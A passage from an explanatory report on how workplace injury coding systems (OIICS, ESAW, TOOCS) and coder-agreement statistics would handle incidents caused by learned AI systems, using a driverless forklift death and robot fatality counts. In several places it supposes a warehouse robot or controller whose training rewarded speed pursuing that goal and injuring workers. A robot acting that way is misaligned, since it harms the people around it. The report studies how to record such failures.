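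An alarm went off. Soon afterwards, a colleague who had heard noises over the radio found the coordinator slumped over the forklift. Investigators believe he had bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered, and pulled out a strip of plastic without pressing the emergency stop. With the obstacle gone, the system reset and the forks came down, crushing him against the wheel cover.

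The investigators published no OIICS codes for this death, but most are easy to work out from the 2012 rules. The coordinator had severe injuries to his chest and jaw, so a coder would probably enter a crushing injury to multiple body parts. The event is most likely contact with objects or equipment. If the coder decided that a vehicle had struck a pedestrian, it would be a transportation incident, which ranks higher.

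The source is the forklift in either case, because coders name the whole vehicle and not just the forks that crushed him. The wheel cover is part of the same vehicle, so the rule about moving and stationary objects isn't needed. If he had been pinned against a wall and nobody could tell which surface did the damage, the coder would have applied that rule and still chosen the forklift. The coder enters the strip of plastic as the secondary source if they decide that it contributed to the contact, and otherwise leaves that field blank.

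These codes identify what crushed the coordinator but not why it moved. The source would still be a forklift if a burst hydraulic hose had dropped the forks or a driver had lowered them without looking. The driver would not appear in the source field, because lowering forks is a normal task and coders presume the injury was accidental. The source would also be a forklift if a learned controller had lowered the forks early because its training had rewarded fast deliveries. The secondary source might differ between these cases, but only because of the plastic.

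A design that let the forks move while someone was under them, combined with a skipped safety step, probably explains the death better than a machine fault does, since the forklift restarted as its manual described. The investigators mention no learned component that could have made a competence error or pursued a goal. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries recommended that employers train workers in the hazards of such vehicles and write the manufacturer's safety requirements into company procedures. An analyst with only the codes could not have arrived at either recommendation, because both depend on knowing that the forklift restarted automatically.

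### Injuries by persons or animals

Under one OIICS rule, when a person injures a worker with an object, coders record the person as the source of the injury. If a robber shoots a shop clerk in the leg, the robber is the source and the handgun is the secondary source. If an animal injures a worker, the animal is the source. Violence and other injuries by persons or animals also come first in the order of precedence, so coders record them ahead of a fall or vehicle crash in the same narrative.

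The bureau used to define the source differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Case and Demographic data*, an older description of the system, defines the source as whatever "directly produced or inflicted" the injury and puts a person who generated the source in the secondary field. Read literally, that makes the gun the source and the robber secondary. The later rule reverses the order, which suggests that the bureau came to think the robber mattered more to users of the statistics than the gun did.

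This rule is the closest thing in OIICS to a precedent for coding autonomy failures, and it has several advantages. It gives behaviour its own category and gives that category precedence. Without that precedence, a robot's harmful choice would be coded as "contact with objects or equipment" whenever the robot hit somebody, which is how most robots cause injuries. The rule also keeps the weapon in the record, so analysts can still count shootings. Coders can apply it without judging mental states, just as they record a dog bite without deciding whether the dog was frightened or hungry. Similarly, a database could record "injury by a learned system" without first settling what a goal is.

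But the analogy depends on animals being easy to recognise. A witness can see that a dog was involved, and the coder needs only the word "dog" in the narrative. A category for learned systems would work the same way only if it covered a kind of thing, and it would then count the wrong events, because the warehouse robot is the same robot whether its relay sticks, its camera system misclassifies a worker as a box or its policy selects the walkway. In the invented warehouse chain where policy collisions largely replaced relay collisions, a coder using a rule modelled on the one for animals would record 40 injuries by learned systems in both years.

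A precedence rule that always put the learned system first would make this worse, because robots break down often enough that it would hide many machine faults. A dog has no mechanical parts, so giving its behaviour priority over a mechanical explanation rarely causes errors. Learned systems can also be hard to recognise. From a distance, a driverless forklift that follows fixed instructions may look much like one with a learned policy, and a short report may not record which it was.

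The part of the rule that covers people is more useful because it requires coders to consider intent. If a worker swings a plank into a colleague's head, coders presume it was an accident unless the report contains information to the contrary, such as an argument beforehand. A codebook for AI could likewise set a default cause and list the evidence that overrides it, but the default would then determine most of the count. Reports of assaults often include a threat or an arrest, while reports of robot collisions seldom include information about a reward function, so a default of "machine fault" would lead coders to record nearly every autonomy failure as a machine fault. A default of "cause unknown" would avoid that error but create a large unknown category.

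### The last thing to go wrong

Two other schemes record what went wrong and what inflicted the injury in separate fields. Countries in the European Union report accidents using the method in *European Statistics on Accidents at Work (ESAW)* (2013), published by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Coders record three stages of an accident: what the victim was doing when the accident happened, the abnormal event that led to it (the "deviation"), and the contact that caused the injury. For each stage they can also enter the object involved, called the "material agent". The object may be the same or different across stages, and some stages have none.

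In Eurostat's scheme, a deviation describes an abnormal event, not the root cause or who was responsible. When several things go wrong in a row, coders record the last one before the injury. Eurostat concedes that in theory this is not the best rule for prevention, since the last thing to go wrong is often not the thing to fix. It chose the rule partly because different coders can apply it consistently, which they could not do with a rule based on usefulness for prevention. The other reason is that accident forms, which Eurostat compares to a photograph rather than an investigation, mostly describe the final moments.

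The regulation behind ESAW requires countries to report at least three of nine variables on causes and circumstances, so a country can comply without reporting deviations.

One group of deviations covers loss of control, with separate codes for machines, transport or handling equipment, hand-held tools, objects and animals. The code for machines explicitly includes unwanted start-up, which OIICS coders could not record as a source in the forklift case. But the group is very broad. Eurostat (2024) reports that 27.4% of fatal accidents at work in the EU in 2022 resulted from losing control of a machine, a tool or transport or handling equipment. That category includes both a lorry driver skidding on ice and a press starting by itself. It would probably also include all three versions of the warehouse robot collision, since a report that a robot hit a worker describes the same loss of control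 each time.

A deviation is also defined relative to what is normal, which makes autonomy failures in particular hard to code. If the speed-trained robot has cut across the walkway on every shift for months, crossing is part of the normal working process. A coder looking for the last abnormal event could reasonably choose the worker bending down to pick up a label. ESAW has a code for a victim whose presence creates a danger. A stuck relay is rare and so looks abnormal, but a policy that pursues the wrong goal may do so every day, and the more regular its behaviour is, the less it looks like a deviation.

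For animals, though, ESAW has separate deviation codes for "loss of control of animal" and "aggression, jostle by animal", a distinction that OIICS coders do not make when they choose a source. ESAW coders could therefore separate a failure to control an animal, such as a horse bolting with a cart, from something the animal did to a person, such as a horse attacking a groom. For machines, ESAW has only the loss-of-control codes. A matching code for machine behaviour would be easy to add but harder to apply, because the warehouse worker cannot see a reward for speed the way a groom can see an attack.

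### The first thing to go wrong

Safe Work Australia's *Type of Occurrence Classification System Edition 3.2* (2025), known as TOOCS, has two fields for what caused an injury. The "agency of injury or disease" is the direct cause of the most serious injury. The "breakdown agency" is the object, substance or circumstance most closely involved when things started to go wrong. If that moment is unclear, coders use the first event in the sequence. For example, if a worker falls off a ladder and a forklift then hits the worker, the ladder is the breakdown agency and the forklift is the agency of injury.

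In one of the manual's worked examples, a forklift runs into a stack of wooden crates, which fall on a worker and cut the worker's face and chest. The crates are the agency of injury and the forklift is the breakdown agency. TOOCS also records the mechanism, the action or event that best describes the circumstances. Both the collision and the falling crates fit, so the coder uses the event that started the trouble and enters a vehicle incident. The manual adds that if the forklift had been properly driven and had only brushed crates stacked precariously ten high, the falling crates might be the main mechanism. A coder therefore has to know how the forklift was moving and how the crates were stacked, and a short report may include neither.

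Several of the Australian rules are meant to aid prevention. When a truck hits a pothole and veers out of control, both are associated with the breakdown, but coders choose the pothole because someone is more likely to act on it to prevent another crash there. Coders ignore the injured worker's own actions, even though these are often central to what went wrong, so that the code identifies equipment or a process that somebody can change. Assaults are an exception, and coders record humans as the breakdown agency and the weapon as the agency of injury, separating the attacker from the weapon much as OIICS coders do.

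Choosing whatever people are likely to fix comes close to what a safety manager wants from an incident database. For learned systems, however, the rule is circular, because a coder who doesn't know whether a relay or a reward function caused the collision can't tell which of them somebody should change. Safe Work Australia tells coders to consult medical reports or the injured worker when a description is poor. A worker can often explain a pothole, but the worker with the broken ankle knows no more about the robot's training than the coder does. Safe Work Australia also tells coders, as OIICS does, to code the whole object and not a component, so the usual breakdown agency for the collision would be the robot.

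The three schemes record the death under the driverless forklift differently. The codings below follow from the published rules, but no agency has issued them.

| Scheme | What injured the coordinator | What went wrong | Where the plastic strip appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIICS, 2012 rules | Forklift, as the source | No separate field; the event is probably contact with objects or equipment | Possibly as the secondary source |
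| ESAW, 2013 edition | Forklift, as the material agent of the contact | Loss of control of a machine (including unwanted start-up) or of handling equipment; possibly the victim's presence | As the object he was handling |
| TOOCS 3.2 | Forklift, as the agency of injury | The plastic if the chain starts with the blocked sensor; the forklift if it starts with the restart | Possibly as the breakdown agency |

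All the schemes would record the forklift, but they differ in what they would record as having gone wrong. An Australian coder could choose the plastic, which would draw attention to how the company wrapped its pallets. A European coder might record an unwanted start-up, which would draw attention to the restart, although the forklift started when its designers meant it to. Both answers are reasonable, but neither records that the forklift would restart without checking under its forks. A field for the origin of an accident adds information that OIICS lacks, but it requires coders to decide where an accident begins, a problem that OIICS coders mostly avoid.

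### What a new code costs

The bureau has revised OIICS several times, and the revisions show that adopting new categories late can break a statistical series. The 2007 revision clarified some directions and titles without interrupting the bureau's statistics. CDC warns that the 2010 redesign significantly changed the selection rules for source and event. The new version, finalized as 2.01, applied to injuries from 2011 onwards. Another full revision, version 3.01, applies from 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* describes the 2011 and 2023 changes as series breaks and notes that the bureau gave the new figures new identifiers in its public databases.

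Analysts cannot simply join the figures from before and after a series break into one trend. In the example of the robber and the handgun, if coders entered the gun as the source before the break and the robber after it, a chart of injuries by source would show a fall in guns and a rise in robbers in 2011, even if robbers had shot as many clerks as the year before. Anyone counting a rare kind of injury is likely to run into a break, because they need many years of data to find enough cases. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) covers deaths from before and after the 2011 break.

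The change most relevant to AI is in the latest revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment*, published in 2020 with the draft of version 3.0, announced codes for technologies that were not yet widely used when the bureau wrote the previous version. It gave drones and self-driving vehicles as examples, but not robots. The bureau was still testing the structure and completed the revision two years later, so the exact codes in version 3.01 may differ from those planned in the draft. The announcement also does not make clear whether a driverless forklift in a warehouse would count as a self-driving vehicle, a forklift or some other machine.

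A code for self-driving vehicles would still be an improvement, because analysts could find every such case and read the narratives. However, it would identify the type of machine but not the cause of the injury. A self-driving van that crashes because a tyre bursts would get the same source code as one that crashes because its learned policy made it overtake on a bend. Of the distinctions that matter for autonomy failures, the code comes closest to recording automation, but it would show only that the vehicle could drive itself, not whether it was doing so at the time or a safety driver was steering.

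The draft also added a field for what the worker was doing, much like the one in ESAW, but the bureau planned to use it only for deaths. In the dock coordinator's case, that field could have recorded that he was clearing an obstruction. The bureau proposed no matching field for what the machine was doing or had been set to do. It extended the order of precedence beyond events to the nature of the injury, the worker's activity and the location, which suggests that it found fixed orderings useful.

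Without a suitable code, people who want to count robot injuries have to search the text. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, from the US institute for workplace safety research, describes how Washington State's investigators look for such cases by searching injury records and inspectors' reports for keywords, and says a standard classification would help. The National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025) reports that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had applied OIICS codes to employers' injury narratives for the first time. If the bureau later adds a code for robots, someone can assign it by rereading those narratives, because an employer who mentions a robot will probably use the word. A later code for autonomy failures would be much harder to apply to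 old records, since few employers in 2023 had reason to record what a machine had been trained to do.

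## How often trained coders agree on the cause of an injury

Statisticians wrote the rules of OIICS and its European and Australian counterparts partly so that different coders would give a case the same code. Researchers test whether they do by having several people code the same cases, or by recoding old cases and comparing the answers. These studies have used survey forms, ambulance reports, hospital charts, news stories and aviation mishaps. None concerned AI, but they show how well people can identify a cause from a short description, and how misleading the usual measures of agreement become when a cause is rare, as autonomy failures may well be.

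### Measuring agreement on a rare cause

Suppose two coders read 100 AI incidents and decide whether each was an autonomy failure. Both say yes to 2 and no to 90. They disagree on the other 8, and each coder says yes to 4 of those. They agree on 92% of all the incidents, but both say yes to only 2 of the 10 that at least one of them called an autonomy failure.

But each coder said yes only six times, and two people who say no to almost everything will agree often, whatever they are reading. If both had scattered their six yeses at random, the agreement expected by chance would be

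$$p_e = 0.06^2 + 0.94^2 = 0.0036 + 0.8836 \approx 0.887$$

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On the scale used in *Ensuring data quality and maximizing efficiency in coding agricultural and forestry injuries* (Scott, Hirabayashi and colleagues, 2022), 0.29 is "fair" agreement and "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. "Fair" seems reasonable here, because the coders agreed on only two of the ten incidents that at least one of them called autonomy failures.

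Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no code, it uses $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of yeses. With $q = 0.06$, chance agreement is only 0.113, and

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{0.92 - 0.113}{1 - 0.113} \approx 0.91$$

The same 100 incidents therefore give 0.29 or 0.91, depending on the formula. The coders' agreement on the 90 noes counts heavily towards AC1, which is fair if the noes were real judgements, but AC1 is much less useful for judging whether the yeses can be trusted. In *Getting the whole story*, a study of unsafe medical care, a second researcher recoded 108 patient reports without seeing the first set of codes. AC1 was 0.69 for the broad domain of the problem and 0.55 for its specific category.

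Kappa and AC1 compare coders with each other. The F1 score compares a coder with an answer that researchers accept as correct. It combines precision, the share of a coder's yeses that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the coder finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the first coder in the example was right about everything, the second coder's precision and recall are both 2 out of 6, and the F1 score is 0.33. The 90 shared noes don't affect the score. When a field has many codes, researchers can calculate F1 for each code and take the plain average, called macro-F1. In this average, a code that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 500 times.

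### A thousand injuries coded again

Measure checked the original codes for 1,000 cases drawn at random from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2011 survey. He compared them with the bureau's gold standard, the codes that regional experts and national reviewers had settled on for the same cases. The original codes had already been through automatic consistency checks and state and national review, so Measure counted only the errors that remained.

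| Field | Original codes that were correct | Correct to two digits | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.8% | 62.0 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 89.1% | 38.2 |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 81.6% | 18.2 |
| Occupation | 68.3% | 83.4% | 46.4 |
| Source | 62.8% | 78.7% | 40.7 |
| Event | 52.4% | 82.1% | 32.2 |

Coders got the event wrong in nearly half the cases, but many of these errors were only in the finer subdivisions. OIICS codes add detail with each digit, so in the event field 4 means a slip, trip or fall, 42 a fall on the same level and 43 a fall to a lower level. Cutting the codes to two digits raised accuracy on events from 52.4% to 82.1%, so coders usually recognized the general kind of event. A codebook for AI incidents should therefore probably not rely on the last digit of a long code to distinguish a machine fault from an autonomy failure.

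The event field had the lowest accuracy even though it has the fewest codes of the three fields, so the number of codes doesn't explain why events were so hard to code. Scott and colleagues count 304 event codes at the finest level of OIICS, compared with 375 for the nature of the injury and 1,139 for the source. In their own recoding experiment, they found that disagreements usually concerned the order of events within an injury or the many OIICS rules. That fits the bureau's results, because choosing an event code requires judging sequence and precedence as well as reading the narrative.

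The gold standard came from resolving disagreements between people. In discussing job titles that fit two occupations, such as "firefighter/paramedic", Measure reports that pairs of the regional experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time. Some of the original codes that Measure scored as errors were probably defensible readings that the national reviewers rejected.

### Fields that are mostly blank

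The bureau coded secondary source correctly 79.4% of the time, one of its higher accuracy rates, but the field's macro-F1 of 18.2 is the lowest in the table. Most injuries have no secondary source, so leaving the field empty is usually correct.

If a field should be blank in 80 of 100 cases and hold a different code in each of the other 20, a coder who always left it blank would be 80% accurate. The F1 score would be 0.89 for "blank" and zero for each of the 20 codes, so the macro-F1, which is the average over all 21 possible answers, would be about 0.04. The macro-F1 is low because the coder missed every code the field was meant to record, while accuracy is high because blanks are common.

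The bureau's coders did better than this imaginary one, but their two-digit accuracy suggests a similar weakness. Accuracy for secondary source rose only from 79.4% to 81.6% when just the first two digits had to match, so only a minority of the errors were mix-ups between neighbouring codes. In the rest, the coders had probably left the field blank when they should have filled it, filled it when they should have left it blank, or named an entirely different kind of object.

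The figure of 18.2 is rough because, with only 1,000 cases, many secondary source codes must have come up only once or twice, and a single mistake can reduce such a code's F1 score to zero. Scott and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion with a different measure. Nine trained coders, working in pairs, independently coded about 1,259 farm and forestry injuries from ambulance reports in Maine and New Hampshire. On secondary source, the pairs agreed 77% of the time even at four digits of detail. Kappa, which the researchers calculated only for the first digit, was 0.26.

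Scott and colleagues did not think this mattered much, because coders so seldom use the field, and they went ahead with plans to have one person code each record. That is sensible for a survey of farm injuries, but it would be a poor choice for a database meant partly to find rare cases. If an AI database added an optional field for a system's goal and its coders reported 95% agreement, that figure would be almost no help in judging whether they could recognise an autonomy failure. The number of incidents that both coders marked, and the number that only one marked, would be far more informative.

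Missing and "unknown" entries also inflated agreement between software and human coders in Canadian hospital data. Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, trained software on injury records from emergency departments and compared its codes with those of human staff. The software matched the staff 98.8% of the time on the type of vehicle a patient had been riding in, a field that is empty for most patients. The figure fell to 84.9% when the researchers removed the missing and "unknown" entries.

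### Causes and descriptions

In the bureau's study, coders were clearly more accurate when recording the resulting injury (body part and nature of injury) than when recording how it came about (source and event). Molinero-Ruiz, Martin-Bustamante and colleagues (2015) found a similar divide in the European scheme, ESAW. Their double-blind study, *How reliable and valid is the coding of the variables*, examined report forms for workers in Catalonia who had taken sick leave after an accident in the last three months of 2010. Kappa was good to excellent for facts about the worker and the workplace, but low to moderate for facts about the cause. Carrillo-Castrillo, Rubio-Romero and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of areas of intervention for public safety policies*, describe the Catalan agreement as moderate for most categories of deviation and contact.

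Other results fit the divide less well. In Scott and colleagues' ambulance reports, the event, which is the causal field, had the highest kappa of any field at 0.85, followed by body part at 0.75, source at 0.73 and nature of injury at 0.57. Those figures are for the first digit only, which partly explains the high agreement on events. At four digits, pairs of coders still agreed slightly more often on the event (54%) than on body part or nature of injury (both 49%).

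In the bureau's figures, the ranking of the fields depends partly on the measure. Accuracy is almost 18 points higher for nature of injury than for source, but macro-F1, which counts rare codes as much as common ones, is slightly higher for source (40.7 to 38.2). Much of nature's advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come from a few very common injuries that coders rarely get wrong. Only body part scores well above the other fields on both measures, and injury reports nearly always name the body part.

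Coders may agree more often on facts that the writer of a report would state outright. Reports usually include words like "forklift" and "ankle", but coders often have to infer the order in which things went wrong, and they will infer it differently. An autonomy failure would be an extreme case of a fact that the writer left out.

Practice also affects agreement. In Portugal, a government office had always coded ESAW data, but officials expected to hand the task to untrained people when electronic forms replaced paper. Jacinto, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the coding reliability of work accidents statistical data*, tested eight variables with the office's experts and two groups of newcomers. The experts' reliability, both with each other and with their own earlier codes, ranged from 68% to 98%. The newcomers' reliability was 5% to 39% lower, depending on the variable. Some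 variables were coded more reliably than others regardless of who coded them, and the researchers took this as a sign that certain codes had problems training couldn't fix and needed rewriting.

Hospital codes allow a stricter test, since researchers can check them against a patient's full chart or a physician's diagnosis. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* (Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of injury coding under that classification. The mean kappa was 0.67, ranging from 0.48 to 0.93. Mean sensitivity (recall) was 61.6%, so on average the codes missed more than a third of the injuries. When a code was present, it was right 74.9% of the time on average.

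These averages give every study equal weight, although some covered tens of patients and others thousands. They also mix external causes with injuries to particular body parts. The descriptive codes were not reliably better, with a sensitivity of 96.0% for hand and wrist injuries but 36.4% for spinal cord injuries.

The review also reports a mean specificity of 91.6%, meaning that coders correctly withheld a code from about 92% of the cases where it didn't apply. That may be good enough for a common injury. But if a database held 1,000 AI incidents, of which 20 were autonomy failures, coders performing at these averages would find 12 of the 20 and wrongly add about 82 others, for a total of about 94. Coders who seldom used the code would probably add fewer incidents wrongly. With a specificity of 99%, they would add about 10, for a total of about 22, which is close to the true count of 20.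 Nearly half of those 22 would still not be autonomy failures, and they would mislead a researcher who read them to learn how autonomy failures happen.

### Farm accidents in the news

AI incident databases rely heavily on news stories, so studies of coding from the news are particularly relevant. AgInjuryNews, an American project, collects news reports of farm injuries and assigns them OIICS codes and a farm-specific code that records, among other things, whether the victim was working. *Coding agricultural injury* (Gorucu, Weichelt and colleagues, 2020) measured how well the project's coders agreed. Two researchers independently coded 1,304 cases for source, event and the farm code, and the study then looked at how extra information and discussion changed the final codes.

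Weichelt, Gorucu and colleagues (2022), in *Agricultural youth injuries*, give the project's kappa as 0.85, which is "almost perfect" on the usual scale. In their own study of 548 injuries to children and teenagers, a second coder coded every case after the first, and a third checked at least a tenth of them. Reviewing an existing code is easier than coding blind, and the reviewer can be swayed by it. Redmond and colleagues say the project's second coder checks the first coder's basic entries for agreement, although the OIICS and farm codes go through a separate process with several coders. The 1,304 cases are better evidence because both researchers began independently.

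So coders can agree very well on what is in a news story about a farm accident. The stories usually include the details coders need, such as that a tractor overturned. Among the 548 youth injuries, coders could not classify the source in 14 cases or the event in 22. They could not determine the farm code in 118, more than a fifth. A child on a tractor might be working or just riding, and a reporter with no reason to ask will not say which. The same farm code had a kappa of only 0.53 in Scott and colleagues' ambulance reports.

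Whether a teenager was working is much easier to determine than whether a robot was pursuing the wrong goal, because a reporter could find out with one phone call to the family. If coders can't decide a fifth of cases because nobody made that call, a code for autonomy failures would probably leave a much larger share undetermined. The farm project's practice of counting undetermined cases separately is worth copying, because forcing coders to guess would make the data less trustworthy while making them look more complete.

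### Sorting human errors in aviation

Coders of aviation accidents have to classify why a person did something, so their task is closer to classifying an AI system's goals than the task of coding falls or forklift accidents. Many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), whose categories range from a pilot's mistakes to the influence of the pilot's employer.

*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014. Most reported acceptable agreement, both between coders and when a coder repeated the work. These results are encouraging, but they depend on what the coders had to do. For *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops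 and asked them to classify 95 causal factors from real accidents, five for each of the system's 19 categories.

That design tests only whether people can sort causes that somebody else has already identified from an account. It also makes every category equally common, which avoids the problem of rare codes. Coders would probably do very well on a similar test for AI, which would give them a statement such as "the policy crossed the walkway because its reward favoured speed" and ask for the right category.

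Agreement was worse under more ordinary conditions. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* describes a test in a small organisation responsible for military air traffic control, with one group of working controllers and one of human factors specialists. It reports low consensus in both groups once they had to choose specific categories. Because the specialists also had low consensus, the result is hard to attribute to the controllers' lack of human factors expertise.

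In a third design, reported in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* by O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 22 military officers applied the US Defense Department's version of HFACS to an interview with someone who had been in a dangerous aviation incident. Their mean agreement was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure that works for more than two coders, but the high agreement was largely about factors that had played no part in the incident. Most items on a long checklist will be irrelevant to any one event, and coders can easily agree to leave out items such as weather on a clear day. This is the blank-field problem again, and correcting for chance did not remove it here.

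### Machine coders and new codes

Software that assigns injury codes has usually learned from codes that people assigned earlier. *Comparison of methods for auto-coding causation of injury narratives* (Bertke, Meyers and colleagues, 2016) describes how this works for workers' compensation claims in Ohio. The better model in the paper gives each word or pair of adjacent words a numerical weight for each event code. The pair "fell off" counts in favour of a fall, but a claim about a driver who fell asleep and went off the road does not contain that pair. The model adds up the weights for a narrative and turns the totals into a probability for each code. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives past narratives the codes that people gave them.

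Bertke and colleagues trained the model on 6,200 claims, tested it on another 1,000, and repeated the process 25 times with different random splits. The model assigned the correct two-digit event code 71% of the time. It identified 95% of overexertion injuries, which made up 194 of every 1,000 claims, but only 2% of injuries to pedestrians hit by vehicles, which made up five of every 1,000.

The researchers removed claims that people had marked "not classifiable" from the training data, but left them in the test data. There were 14 such claims per 1,000. The model had no training examples of this code, so it assigned a cause to every one of them. A new code for autonomy failures would also start without examples, and software trained on old records would file every such incident under an existing cause, sometimes with high confidence.

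The Bureau of Labor Statistics has far more training data, but has the same difficulty whenever its codes change. Measure trained a neural network on more than a million coded injuries. The network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the bureau's manual process, and coded 69.8% of events and 75.8% of sources correctly. A model can outperform the people whose coding it was trained on when their mistakes are scattered, because no single mistake is common enough to learn. But it will learn a mistake that nearly everyone makes, so if coders always enter a machine fault when they see the word "malfunctioned", the model will too.

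Measure warned that new versions of the classification systems might force the bureau back to manual coding until it had enough new examples. The neural network might need fewer of them because some of what it had learned, such as the similar meanings of "RN" and "nurse", would carry over. This would help more with a new code for self-driving vehicles, whose narratives contain distinctive words, than with a code whose defining fact is missing from the narrative.

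More data of the same kind may not help much either. Mukhi and colleagues expanded their data from two years of Canadian records (about 317,000 cases) to seven (about 976,000). Accuracy on the direct cause of injury, a field with 861 codes, rose from 77.9% to 79.1%. They suspected that the rare codes were still too rare to learn, and suggested training on fewer of the common cases or writing artificial examples of the rare ones. An AI incident database is much smaller. If one in 50 of roughly 1,800 incidents were an autonomy failure, there would be 36 examples to learn from.

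Language models can apply a new code from a written definition, as the MIT tracker's models do with AI incidents, so they don't need thousands of previously coded examples. But someone still has to check their work against correctly coded cases. At the same 2% rate, a random sample of 1,000 incidents would contain only 20 autonomy failures, and the checkers would have to identify those 20 correctly.

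Researchers who only want to count incidents don't need to settle on one code for each. Bertke and colleagues added up the probabilities that their model gave each code across all 1,000 test claims. The model labelled 237 claims as workers struck by an object, while the probabilities added up to 208, closer to the true number of 195. It labelled only one claim as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle, but the probabilities added up to five, which was correct. The method worked because the probabilities were well calibrated, so codes given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. The gain was smaller on injury records from another source. To count autonomy failures this way, researchers would first have to establish how often a given kind of report turns out to describe one.

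### Intent as the nearest comparison

No field in these studies records a machine's goal. The closest equivalent is human intent, which also concerns the reason for an act and may leave no trace in the injury. Coders have trouble identifying it. In Scott and colleagues' ambulance reports, kappa for whether an injury was intentional was 0.61, well below the figure for events, with a wide margin of error (0.48 to 0.73) because few cases were intentional. In Paleczny and colleagues' review, hospital codes for self-harm had a sensitivity of 35.5%, the lowest of any category, which means that nearly two thirds of the people who had harmed themselves did not have the code.

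Autonomy failures could be even harder to code. Hospital staff can ask a patient what happened, and ambulance crews may hear it from a witness, but usually only the developer knows a robot's reward function. But a patient may have reasons to hide self-harm, while a developer's training records can be inspected and a policy can be rerun. Coders with access to such material might identify a robot's goal more reliably than hospital staff identify a person's intent. The injury studies can't settle this, because nobody in them had comparable evidence.

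Their kappas don't transfer to AI incidents in any case, since kappa depends on how common a cause is. Suppose the two coders in the opening example had both said yes to 46 incidents, both said no to 46, and disagreed on the other 8, four each way as before. They would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would have been 0.84 instead of 0.29. The 0.85 for farm news, where vehicles and tractors are very common, doesn't show how well coders would agree on a cause that appears in one incident out of 50.

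Researchers have begun to measure directly how often coders agree on AI incidents. To check whether the codes are also correct, they would need a separate record of the cause, similar to the hospital chart for an injury. Coders could work from the news report of each incident while investigators used the system's logs to establish the cause independently. The researchers could then compare the codes with the investigators' findings.

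## Finding robot injuries in records without a robot code

Industrial robots reached American factories in 1961, three decades before the Bureau of Labor Statistics released OIICS. The versions of OIICS that the bureau used up to 2022 still had no code for robots alone, so researchers had to search the narratives to find robot injuries. If an AI incident database adds a code for autonomy failures in a few years, researchers will have to search its older records the same way.

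Even single deaths were easy to miss. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) described a robot-related death involving a fixed pole in the robot's work area as the first documented case in the United States, based on the information NIOSH then had. Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm struck and killed a worker at a car plant.

### Deaths in the fatality census

Layne, a NIOSH researcher, counted robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017 by searching the narratives in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of workplace deaths. The census staff use death certificates, news reports and government investigations, usually with at least two documents for each death, so they know more about each case than most coders do.

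Layne's keywords were "robot", "cobot" (a robot built to work alongside people), "autonomous", "driverless", "self-driven", "laser guided", "bionic", "exoskeleton" and the abbreviations AGV and LGV, for autonomous and laser-guided vehicles. "Lifting arm" also counted if the narrative contained injection moulding, die casting, a stamp press or a palletizer. Layne left out brand names because the bureau removes them from the narratives.

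Layne then reviewed the hits by hand. Layne kept a death if a robot arm knocked someone into another machine, even if that machine was the immediate cause, or if someone fell from a height while maintaining a robot. Layne excluded a death if "robot" only described part of the worker's regular job. Keyword searches return some irrelevant cases. For example, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include an employee who died of natural causes in 2023.

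After the review, Layne counted 41 deaths, spread over many source codes. The older cases are recoded here to match the version of OIICS introduced in 2011.

| Source of injury | Robot deaths |
|---|---|
| Metal, woodworking and special material machinery | 13, including 6 under moulding and similar machines |
| Miscellaneous machinery | 11, including 9 under product assembly machines |
| Material and personnel handling machinery | 3 |
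| Other machinery | 2 |
| Vehicles | 7, including 4 under off-road and industrial vehicles |
| Everything else | 5 |

An analyst could not have found the 41 deaths using these codes. The code for product assembly machinery includes machines that are not robots, and a surgical robot would fall under a catch-all code for medical equipment. The event codes don't identify robots either. Coders put 25 of the 41 deaths under "caught in running equipment or machinery", which also covers accidents with other machines.

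The narratives became more detailed over time. From 1992 to 2004, 10 of 19 (52.6%) included the type of robot, such as a welder or a forklift. From 2005 to 2017, 20 of 22 did (90.9%). The number of deaths with maintenance mentioned in the narrative also rose, from 8 to 16. Layne suggests that safety specialists were paying more attention to robots and that the bureau had given coders more room to write, so the increase may reflect fuller records rather than more maintenance deaths. Layne therefore treats these figures as minimums.

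The total of 41 is probably also too low. "Robot" appears in 36 of the 41 narratives, and Layne acknowledges that searching for words such as "manipulator" and "effector" might have found more cases. Layne reports that the bureau was considering separate codes for robots, which would make such searches unnecessary for new deaths.

### Forty-one deaths or 61

When it launched a robotics research centre, NIOSH (2017) announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related workplace deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, also at NIOSH, later found 41 between 1992 and 2017. Nine of those 41 occurred from 2013 to 2017, so Layne's count through 2015 is between 32 and 41, at least 20 fewer than the earlier figure.

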